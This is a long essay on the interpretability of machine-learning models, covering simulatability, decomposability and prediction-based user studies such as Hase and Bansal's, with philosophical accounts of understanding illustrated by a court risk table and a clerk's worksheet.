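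A weight like this can therefore have a fairly intuitive explanation, but the explanation has to mention something other than the weight itself. The same can happen when no relevant input is missing. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need age to correct the blood pressure reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest version. One input is a signal plus noise, *s* + *d*, and the other is the noise *d* alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the noise gets a weight of −1 although it contains no information about the signal. This weight is easy to understand, but only if one looks at both inputs together.

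Strongly correlated inputs create a more serious problem for Räz's reply, because their weights can mislead people about the model as well as the world. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 with the outcome. If all three variables have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, the weight on the first input is

(0.60 − 0.99 × 0.58) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.30

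and the same calculation with 0.60 and 0.58 swapped gives the other input a weight of about −0.70. Someone who reads the −0.70 would expect the prediction to fall when that input rises. But the two inputs nearly always rise together, and when both go up by one unit, the prediction goes up by about 0.59. The negative weight is correct for a case in which one input changes and the other stays fixed, which hardly ever happens. It also adds almost nothing to accuracy, since the two inputs together account for 37% of the variation in the outcome and the better one alone accounts for 36%.

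In *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that similar inputs in real physics data often received large weights with opposite signs, even when there was plenty of data. One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 inputs, many of which are slightly different averages of the same physical quantity. They argue that people should interpret weights only if the weights are stable across samples and similar inputs get similar weights. A standard penalty on large weights helps with both, but the pattern of weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and no particular strength is the right one for interpretation. They conclude that choosing a smaller set of inputs is important.

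But developers can manipulate the explanation through their choice of inputs. Hu and Yang (2026), in *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, prove that adding a single suitable input to a linear model can reverse the signs of any chosen weights without changing the other signs. A large set of candidate inputs is very likely to contain a suitable one, and the altered weights can even look statistically stronger. A company could therefore make its model look sensible by adding plainly named inputs until every weight had the sign that readers expected. Signs also change without any intent to deceive. Hu and Yang cite a study of economic growth that used nearly 89 million regressions, in which half of the 18 leading variables changed sign in more than 2% of the sampled results.

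## The view that a model is understood when people can predict what it will do

Another way to judge whether people understand a model is by whether they can predict what it will do. This doesn't require them to look inside the model, as working through it or explaining its parts does. On this view, a loan officer who can usually guess a credit model's next decision understands the model fairly well, even if she has never seen its weights.

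### The case for testing predictions

Researchers can compare people's predictions with a model's outputs and count the matches, but they cannot observe understanding directly. People who report that they understand a model may be mistaken.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) defend this approach in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They start from the common belief that a linear classifier is easy to interpret, and suggest that this is because a user can form a mental picture of the classifier and predict its output for any input. They also cite psychological research on the function of explanations, which is to help people learn rules that carry over to new cases. Someone who has learned a real rule from an explanation should be able to apply it to inputs they have never seen.

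The test also works for models that nobody could run by hand. Suppose the court replaced its points table with a network of a billion weights. The defence lawyer could not calculate a single rating by hand in her lifetime, and nobody could tell her what every weight means. But if she studies some past ratings, then predicts 100 new ones, half of them high risk, and gets 90 right, she knows something about the network that a colleague who gets 50 right does not.

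Prediction is also useful in practice. *CoAX* (2026) treats the ability to anticipate an AI's output as a foundation for improving a model, auditing it and using it to support decisions. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) more modestly regard prediction as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding. They also treat helping people predict a model as a minimal requirement for explanations, since explanations that can't do this in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. Their view is easier to defend because it treats failure to predict as a bad sign without treating success as proof of understanding.

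### How simulation came to mean prediction

For Lipton, simulating a model meant carrying out its calculations. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, published the same year, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They tried this out in a pilot study in which three people each answered 21 questions about which group a new image belonged to.

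In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two prediction tasks, which they named forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. They did not use the word "simulatability" or cite Lipton, but other researchers soon merged the two ideas. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* cites Lipton for "human simulatability" but explains it as whether a user can easily predict the model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) defined a simulatable model as one whose behaviour a person can predict on new inputs, and used the two tasks to test for this. By November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described simulatability as "initially proposed" to measure how accurately people predict a model's outputs from its explanations, which leaves out Lipton's meaning entirely.

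The change is easy to miss because anyone who can work through a model can also predict its output, given enough time. But someone can predict the output without being able to work through the model, as the loan officer shows. She may rely on a rule of thumb that usually gives the same answer as the model for different reasons, and she will not know when the rule is about to fail.

A prediction test may not reveal this either. Correcting the pneumonia model's drop in risk after age 100 affected only 28 of 5,000 patients. A test with 32 randomly chosen patients would include any of those 28 only about one time in six. Someone could therefore get a perfect score without knowing about a fault that a doctor could see on the graph for age. Researchers could add very old patients to the test, but only if they already suspected a problem there.

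In Lipton's sense of simulatability, people work from the model's own parameters, but in a prediction test they usually also get explanations, so their scores depend on more than the model. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats simulation tests as a way to assess whether an explanation is faithful and intelligible. Colin and colleagues point out that an explanation can fail on either count. A full list of a network's parameters is perfectly faithful but nobody could use it, while a very simple explanation may be easy to grasp but wrong about the model. People would predict badly in both cases, and nobody could tell why from their scores alone.

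Researchers often isolate the effect of explanations by reporting the simulatability gain, which is people's accuracy at predicting the model with explanations minus their accuracy without them. But the gain does not measure how predictable the model is. If explanations raise people's accuracy from 50% to 70% on one model and from 90% to 91% on another, the first model has the larger gain even though the second is much easier to predict.

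### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. For example, the lawyer reads a new defendant's file and predicts whether the court's network will rate him as high risk. In some studies she would first see explanations of other defendants' ratings, and in others she would see an explanation of this defendant's rating with the rating itself removed.

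In counterfactual simulation, a person sees the model's output for one input and predicts its output for an altered version of that input. The lawyer might see her client's file, the high-risk rating and an explanation that highlights his missed hearing. She then predicts how the network would rate him if the file showed no missed hearing.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of the counterfactual task, the lawyer would have to find a change that gives her client a low rating. Hase and Bansal switched to predicting the effect of a given change because it is easier to run on a large scale. Most later work has followed them, although *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still has participants change an input to get a different prediction. The two versions may give different results, because the original lets the lawyer choose a change she is sure about, while the later one makes her predict the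 effect of whatever change the researchers picked.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* proposes answering "what-if" questions as a better criterion of intelligibility than predicting outputs. Anyone who can predict every output can also predict the effect of any change, but people can sometimes predict the effect of a change without being able to predict the output. Suppose a linear model classifies texts as positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. A reader can tell from the weight for "awful" alone how deleting that word would change the score. Such what-if questions are about as close to decomposability as to simulatability.

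### Guessing the right answer instead of the model's answer

Prediction tests have a serious flaw when the model is accurate. A participant who ignores the model and gives the right answer will usually match its prediction.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right with probability *a*, and the participant knows the right answer with probability *h*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

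agreement = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

Hase and Bansal trained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with about 81% accuracy. Someone who classifies every review correctly (*h* = 1) would match this network about 81% of the time without having learned anything about it.

Subtracting a baseline does not solve the problem, because an explanation that highlights the most emotional words may help people judge the review itself. If it raises *h* from 80% to 90%, agreement with the network rises from 68.6% to 74.8%. This six-point gain in measured simulatability comes only from participants reading the reviews better.

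Choosing test items so that the model is right on exactly half of them removes most of the problem. With *a* = 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of *h*, so knowing the right answers no longer helps. This assumes that people's errors are independent of the model's, but people may well find the same reviews difficult, so some of the problem may remain.

Some later studies have not done this. For the human test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), researchers chose 20 texts from each of two datasets so that every model classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. A participant who classified every text correctly would have agreed with each model on 80% to 90% of the texts, and so would have appeared to simulate the models very well.

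### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal ran the first tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model. Other researchers had run simulation tests before, but none had combined these four controls:

- **Separate test items.** Some explanations give the answer away. For example, one common method displays an estimate of the model's output. Hase and Bansal therefore never explained the outputs that participants had to predict. Three earlier studies had used the same items for both purposes.
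- **A baseline without explanations.** Participants first made their predictions after seeing examples of the model's behaviour with no explanations, so the researchers could subtract what people learned from the examples alone.
- **Balanced items.** The model was right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. In the counterfactual test, the altered input also had a 50% chance of keeping the original prediction, so participants could not succeed by always answering "no change".
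- **Forced answers.** Participants had to predict every output. Suppose an explanation gives a perfect rule that applies to only 5 of 100 inputs. People who may skip the rest would score 100%, while people who have to guess the rest would score about 52.5%.

The researchers trained and tested 32 undergraduates who had all studied some computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the final data contained 2,166 responses from 39 tests. One set of neural networks classified film reviews, and another used details such as education and job to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

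In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, its correct answer and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

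Each participant used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME approximates the model around a single input with a linear model, and lists a few important features with their weights. Anchor gives a rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The Decision Boundary method shows a series of small edits that eventually change the prediction. The Prototype method uses a different neural network, which classifies an input by its similarity to typical examples, and shows the closest example. The Composite method combines the other four.

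The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The two left columns and the two right columns divide the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
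| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the income model, and Prototype explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Even these are rather uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 to 20 points, and twenty comparisons would produce about one significant result by chance on average. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The intervals for the other results extend roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimate, so the experiment does not show that the other methods are useless.

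Two of the altered film reviews suggest why explanations help with some predictions but not others. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME attributed this mainly to "funny" and "moment", and the altered review kept both words. After seeing LIME or Prototype explanations, participants correctly predicted that the rating would stay positive in five of six answers, up from three of six. Another review called a film "bittersweet", and Anchor gave that word as the condition for a positive rating. The altered review replaced it with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. Participants had no basis for a prediction, because the rule showed only that "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive rating, and they needed to know whether it was necessary. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

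Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether participants would answer correctly. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was similar. Composite explanations received some of the highest ratings for income records but raised accuracy by only 0.33 points. Developers who relied on people's opinions of which explanations were helpful could easily have chosen ones that did little to improve accuracy.

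Colin and colleagues criticised the design because participants saw the correct answers while learning, which could bias them, and always made predictions without explanations first, so practice could affect the second round. The second criticism casts some doubt on the two positive results but does less to explain why most methods showed no clear gain, since practice would normally improve people's scores. However, participants could not look back at the 16 examples during the forward test, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

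### When heatmaps help

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with image classifiers. They gathered data from 1,150 people online and assigned each person to a single condition, which removed the practice effect. Participants saw images with the model's predictions, and most also saw heatmaps of the regions that supposedly mattered. Each of the three rounds had five training images followed by seven test images without heatmaps. People could look back at the training images, so they did not have to rely on memory.

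Instead of subtracting the baseline, the researchers divided by it:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

The score is the average over the three rounds, and a score above 1 means that the explanations helped. One group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention. That group's scores were between 0.94 and 1.02, so the unrelated heatmaps did not help.

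The first classifier had learned to label images as huskies or wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The best heatmap method, Grad-CAM, had a utility of 1.34. In the last round, people who had trained with it correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations. The classifier was right on only half of the images, so recognising wolves would not have helped people predict its outputs. This is good evidence for the prediction view, because people learned a rule for predicting the network's outputs and applied it to new images, though nobody could have worked through the network by hand.

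The second classifier distinguished between leaves from two plant families. The best methods had a utility of 1.13. Here the researchers did not control for prior knowledge, because they did not expect the participants to know botany. The gain may therefore have come partly from participants learning to tell the leaves apart, which would also help them predict an accurate classifier. Saliency, the method that did best on leaves, was among the worst for huskies and wolves.

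The third task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The model often confused the two species, and the researchers again balanced its right and wrong predictions. None of the six heatmap methods helped. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because heatmaps show which parts of an image affect the model's prediction, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether the model is responding to their shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

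The experiment also raises doubts about a popular substitute for human tests. Developers often measure an explanation's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it marks as most important and recording how far the model's confidence drops. This measure is similar to the score for highlighted words that Hsia and colleagues gamed. Colin and colleagues found that it was at best weakly related to how useful explanations were to people, and possibly negatively related. Some of the methods that scored highest on it were among the least useful.

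### Confidence without accuracy

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes how later studies have replaced some human participants with language models, but human experiments have continued. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a language model's own explanations help people predict its answers. Twenty-eight people saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question. A question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car, for example, might be changed to ask about a sports car.

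Explanations raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would rate police work as dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. The kind of alteration affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the alteration. A researcher could therefore make a model look easy or hard to simulate by choosing which questions to ask. Hong and Roth told participants to predict GPT-4's answer instead of giving their own, which discourages people from guessing the true answer but does not prevent it.

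Baer and colleagues removed this problem by inventing a task that nobody could know about beforehand. Two hundred people saw jagged curves and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each in class A or class B. Every curve was a random line that hid an extra peak (class A) or valley (class B). A heatmap marked the relevant stretch but did not show which class it indicated. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

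The researchers made some heatmaps less accurate by shifting them sideways. When the heatmap covered the whole hidden feature, participants predicted 69% of the classes correctly. They scored 62.5% with 85% overlap, 54.4% with 70% overlap, and 52.5% with 55% overlap, which is barely better than guessing. Yet 37% of the people with the worst heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the best ones.

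Even with perfect heatmaps, many people stayed close to chance, but 23 of 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Someone guessing would do this well only about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all of these people must have learned something. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of the 23 mentioned peaks or valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern, such as the curve's overall trend, and two described none.

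Some of these people may have known the AI's rule without being able to put it into words, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. Others may have learned to use the heatmap, which stayed on the screen throughout the test, without working out the rule. Their predictions can't distinguish these possibilities. If accurate prediction is all that understanding requires, the nine people who described the wrong pattern understood the AI as well as the twelve who described the right one.

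## The view that neither proxy amounts to understanding

Nine people in Baer and colleagues' experiment described the wrong pattern. Asking them how the AI would classify the same curve with its peak removed would have exposed the mistake, because anyone who believed the AI was using the overall trend would have expected it to choose the same class. Some philosophers of science think that the ability to answer such questions is much closer to understanding than either of Lipton's notions. If they are right, a person can work through a model or explain each of its parts without understanding it, and can understand a model that nobody could work through.

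These philosophers distinguish understanding from the feeling of having understood. *Understanding Physics* (2021) recounts J. D. Trout's objection that scientists have often had this feeling about explanations that were wrong, and concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Many philosophers speak instead of "grasping", which Räz says must be something that people can teach, acquire and verify in one another. Lipton's decomposability is open to a similar objection because it requires an "intuitive" explanation of every part, and an explanation can seem intuitive but be wrong, as with the weight on flu vaccination.

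### The clerk's worksheet

Suppose the court that uses the points table has a clerk fill in a worksheet for each defendant. The clerk copies three entries from the file into boxes A, B and C. He doubles A, adds three if B contains a tick, adds twice C, and writes "high" if the result is seven or more. The worksheet is the points table without its labels. The clerk finishes each one in half a minute and never makes a mistake, so the table is simulatable for him in Lipton's (2016) sense, even though he does not know that the result is about reoffending.

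With the labels restored, every line would have a plain explanation, so the table would be decomposable too. The clerk might still know very little about how it treats people. Let *c* be the number of earlier convictions and *m* the number of missed court dates, and let *y* be 1 for defendants under 25 and 0 for everyone else. Then

score = 2*c* + 2*m* + 3*y*

A missed date adds as much as a conviction, so apart from age only the total *c* + *m* matters. Defendants aged 25 or over are high risk if this total is at least four, and younger defendants if it is at least two. Someone who has noticed this can also work out what would happen if the court moved the threshold:

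| Points needed for high risk | Total needed at 25 or over | Total needed under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 |

The clerk could fill in worksheets for twenty years without noticing that raising the threshold to eight would help only younger defendants, or that lowering it to six would harm only older ones.

In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding something as the ability to draw correct what-if inferences about it. People understand more as they can draw more of these inferences, and more precise ones. On this view, understanding a model takes more than "solving" it, or deriving a particular result. It also involves adapting the model to new situations, anticipating which ingredients fit together and judging which parts matter most when people apply it to the world. Similarly, they say that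 someone who runs ready-made simulation software may get answers easily without being able to tell what would happen if part of the simulation were different, or where it stops being applicable. Räz draws on their work for one of his criteria, which is that people grasp a representation to the extent that they can reason about it, manipulate it or use it to make counterfactual inferences.

The clerk can partly meet this standard on paper. He can fill in a second worksheet to find out whether a defendant would still be high risk without a missed date. He can also cross out the seven, write in an eight and score everybody again. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can't object to his reliance on paper, because they count external aids as part of what does the understanding and hold that the modeller and the model understand as a pair. By the same reasoning, a person with a computer might count as understanding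 a network of a billion weights, since the two together could answer any question about an altered input.

The worksheet argument still holds after this reply, but in a narrower form. By filling in more worksheets, the clerk answers questions only about particular files. He can't know that raising the threshold to eight would help nobody aged 25 or over, however long their record, unless he sees how the lines combine. He also needs the labels to judge where the table applies, for example whether to count a hearing that the court cancelled. So running a model repeatedly answers many what-if questions, but it is not enough for understanding the model.

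### Anticipating results without calculating them

Other people seem to understand a model they can't run. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed a general criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible, which depends on context so that it fits different periods in the history of science. In the version from de Regt's 2017 book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without "performing exact calculations". For example, someone who pictures a gas as bouncing molecules can tell that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much.

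Räz extends this criterion from theories to machine-learning models. The defence lawyer meets it for the points table if she can see that a longer record never lowers the score and that defendants under 25 are rated high risk with a record half as long.

In a linear model, this ability is closely related to decomposability. Anyone who can explain a weight knows whether increasing its input raises or lowers the score, and since the inputs do not interact, this holds for every defendant. But a reader can foresee that raising x12 will raise the output without knowing what x12 measures, so a model with anonymous inputs can satisfy the criterion without being decomposable.

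The criterion has less in common with simulatability. The linear model with 1,000 inputs takes hours to work through by hand, but a reader can tell immediately that another missed court date would add the same amount to everyone's score. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives a more extreme example from the theory of the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the theory's predictions as a series of ever finer corrections, and by the tenth level the integrals are almost impossible to solve. But physicists can identify how the result scales with the strength of the force and where it becomes infinite. Gambhir and colleagues call this a partial interpretation, and classify the calculation as a whole as difficult to interpret.

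De Regt's criterion cannot support the worksheet argument because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, it states only a sufficient condition for understanding. The clerk fails to anticipate anything, but he might still understand the table in some other way. The worksheet argument therefore has to rest on Kuorikoski and Ylikoski. A sufficient condition is enough for the opposite case, because if people who can anticipate a model's behaviour understand it, then understanding it does not require working through the calculations.

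It is less clear that being able to predict a model's behaviour is sufficient for understanding it. According to *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, de Regt's criterion seems to imply that physicists already understand quantum mechanics, although Richard Feynman said that nobody does. The lawyer would be in a similar position if she could predict every rating but didn't know why a missed hearing should count as much as a conviction. Räz's more cautious view seems right. He thinks people must know to some extent what a model does in order to understand it, because they can't ask why it behaves as it does until they know how it behaves. But he does not think this knowledge is sufficient for full understanding.

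In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt comes close to the prediction view. He describes understanding as the skill of using a theory to predict how its target will behave, and no longer requires the theory to be true. On this account, the nine people who believed in the wrong pattern may have understood the AI, provided they actually used that pattern to make their predictions. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would probably disagree, because they require what-if inferences to be correct, and an inference from the trend would be wrong whenever the peak changed and the trend did not.

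### When every part has an explanation

Decomposability can also fail to provide understanding even when people explain every part correctly. A simulation of the universe based on Newton's law of gravity has no mysterious parts, and Gambhir and colleagues call it fully explainable, meaning that physicists can connect it to what they already know. But the researchers add that it is often still difficult to explain the particular shapes of galaxies. Physicists often need separate theories of large-scale behaviour to do that.

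Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, find the same problem in the training of neural networks. At each step, the training algorithm adjusts the weights in a direction that should reduce the error, and developers can inspect every adjustment. Yet researchers are still trying to explain why some networks predict well despite fitting noisy training data perfectly, or suddenly begin to predict well long after memorising their training examples. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to properties that training shares with complex systems in nature. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, each adjustment affects the next, and the course of training depends on the data. They suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how the networks learn.

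Their argument concerns training, but Lipton defined decomposability for the trained model, so the argument is not a direct counterexample. The galaxies are closer to a counterexample, but they are far more complicated than most models that people call decomposable. Anyone who knows what the lines in the points table mean can find the rule about totals in a few minutes.

### Why linear models and trees are interpretable

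Räz looked for a property that makes both linear models and decision trees interpretable, and found that the two have very little in common. Small trees are not generally linear, smooth or continuous, and their predictions can go up and then down as an input rises. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which predict the same number for every input.

People also come to understand linear models and decision trees differently. Changing an input to a linear model by a given amount has the same effect on the output in every case, so someone can learn that effect from a single case. Readers can't infer how one branch of a tree behaves from another, so they have to start with the whole diagram, see how it divides up the cases and then look at the predictions.

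Lipton's two notions play only a small role in Räz's account. Räz lists four properties that make linear models interpretable: a simple geometrical shape, contributions that add up, effects that are the same everywhere, and weights that have an intuitive meaning. He equates the last with decomposability, and he mentions simulatability only in a footnote, as a computational advantage.

Räz finds that models become harder to interpret along four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregularly the output responds to a single input, and how complicated the interactions between inputs are. He doubts that anyone can combine these into a single score. Even a small decision tree can contain interactions among several inputs, which ought to make it hard to understand, but these interactions take the simple form of a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

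The dimensions also trade off against each other. A GAM excludes interactions but allows curves of almost any shape. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) allow some interactions but build the formula from straight segments. To decide how large the formula should be, MARS penalises both extra inputs and extra splits. No theory determines how much weight each penalty should have, so developers make a practical choice.

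These dimensions help explain why the amount of calculation is a poor guide to understanding. Reading a value off an irregular curve takes no longer than reading it off a straight line, so the shape of the curves in a GAM hardly affects whether a person can work through the model, but it greatly affects whether they can anticipate what the model will do.

### Whether interpretability is a problem in its own right

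In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether people should pursue interpretability. She argues that the term lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea* that she also argues that people can state the goals interpretability serves, such as justifying a model or addressing discrimination, without mentioning interpretability, and should pursue them in those terms. For example, a bank could check whether its loan model discriminates against women by comparing the model's decisions on men and women with similar finances, without having to understand the model. Grote takes a similarly practical view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem to the extent that it could prevent models from generalising or make doctors' decisions with them worse.

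Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan's conclusion is too quick. Interpretability may be valuable in itself, and it may also be useful for many purposes, like money, which people have good reason to want even though they can describe everything they want to buy without mentioning it.

The pneumonia model supports this comparison, because Caruana and colleagues discovered the problem with chest pain just by reading its graphs. Krishnan's advice works well for goals and dangers that people can list in advance, but it helps little with faults nobody has thought of.

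The charge that interpretability has no precise meaning also has answers. Räz points out that mathematicians prove theorems by many methods but can still check whether each proof is acceptable. Similarly, people can understand a GAM and a decision tree by different means and still be clear about what they understand in each case.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) responds by treating understanding as the fundamental concept. He calls a model interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough. People understand why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate the explanation's information about causes. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank refused her loan because of her income might use this to work out how much more she would need to earn.

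Fleisher's definition makes interpretability depend on the person. The points table suggests that it should, since the table is interpretable for the lawyer but not for the clerk, although both can calculate every score. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, also accepts some dependence on the audience but warns against treating interpretability as purely subjective. Fleisher's emphasis on abilities guards against this, because other people can check whether someone has them.

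Fleisher's definition shows that "interpretable" can have a coherent meaning, but it is much less useful for measurement. He does not say how much understanding is enough, and his account of understanding, like de Regt's, gives only a sufficient condition. He also defines "transparent" the same way as "interpretable", which removes Lipton's distinctions between understanding a whole model, its parts and its training. Stein and Raidl note that philosophers have no universally accepted definition of understanding, so Fleisher has to some extent replaced one disputed term with another. A clear definition also does not answer Krishnan's other argument, that people could often reach their goals without interpretability.

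### What the proxies are still good for

A proxy does not have to be the same as the thing it stands for. Doctors take people's temperature to detect infections, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. The example of the clerk shows that being able to work through a model is not the same as understanding it, but one example does not show that the two rarely occur together. People who work through a model usually have a reason to, as the lawyer does, and probably learn something about it in the process. Slack and colleagues found that people got worse at both running models and answering what-if questions as the number of operations grew, which is some evidence that the two abilities are related.

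But the relationship could easily break down if developers began to optimise for simulatability. A company that had to prove its model simulatable could give auditors a worksheet like the clerk's, which would let them get every score right while learning almost nothing.

Failing a test can be informative even when passing it is not. If understanding a model requires knowing something about what it does, then someone who can predict nothing about its behaviour does not understand it, even if they believe they do. Failing to work through a model is weaker evidence. It counts heavily against someone who claims to understand the points table, since anyone who knows which three numbers to add can easily add them, but it counts for almost nothing in the nuclear physics example, because nobody can do the calculation.

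The philosophers' own criteria also need tests. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, observes that people attribute understanding to others based on what they can do, and suggests the number and diversity of questions a person can answer as a rough measure. But even the points table allows unlimited what-if questions, so researchers have to choose which to ask. Their choice can matter a great deal, as it did in Hong and Roth's experiment. To test de Regt's criterion, researchers would have to decide which consequences of a model are characteristic and stop people from calculating, perhaps by giving them only a few seconds to answer.

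Experiments based on these criteria would look a lot like the prediction tests researchers already run. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest measuring how much understanding an external aid provides by comparing the correct what-if inferences people can make with and without it. This is nearly the same as Hase and Bansal's measure of how much explanations help in counterfactual simulation. Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, concludes that Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account is evaluative, which suggests that it offers a way to judge understanding rather than a definition of it. If so, the ability to answer what-if questions is also a proxy, though a better one than the ability to calculate outputs, at least when the questions are general. Asked for another defendant's score, the lawyer and the clerk would do equally well, but only the lawyer could say whether raising the threshold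 to eight would ever help a 40-year-old.

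## What has been measured without an agreed protocol

To test whether the court's points table is simulatable, researchers would have to decide whether to recruit lawyers or members of the public, whether to allow calculators, how long to wait for an answer, and whether to accept an answer of six when the table gives seven. There is no standard for these choices or for how many people have to succeed. Decomposability is even harder to test, because researchers first need a task that shows whether someone can explain a part of the model. As late as June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues described the field's evaluation protocols as inconsistent.

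Many researchers avoid choosing a protocol by not testing anyone. Billa and colleagues, for example, count linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight show what its input contributes. Researchers who ran experiments chose very different protocols, and some of their findings depend on those choices.

### Running models on a worksheet

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came closest to testing simulatability in Lipton's sense. They asked whether people could run a model on a given input and get the correct output, and whether they could tell what the output would be after a small change to the input, an ability the paper calls "what if" local explainability. They give the example of a defence attorney, who needs both abilities and may want to check a client's risk score and argue about what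 would have changed it.

In one study, 1,000 paid online participants worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree was shown as an ordinary diagram. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet that broke the calculation into steps, and the answer was yes if the final number was above 0.5. The neural network came with the same kind of worksheet for every unit. A sample worksheet for a network with only two inputs has 18 multiplications. The data were artificial and the inputs had names like "a" and "b", so nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the subject.

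Next, people saw the same model with one input slightly changed, for example from −85 to −89, and gave the new answer. For the logistic regression and the network, their earlier calculations stayed on the screen, but there were no blanks for new ones. Slack and colleagues chose the inputs so that half the original answers were yes, half the new answers were yes, and the answer changed half the time. People who guessed, always said yes or always repeated their first answer would therefore score about 50% on the second question.

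The table shows the results for the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had fully tried to find the right answers.

| Model | Ran the model correctly | Answered "what if" correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
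| Expected from guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

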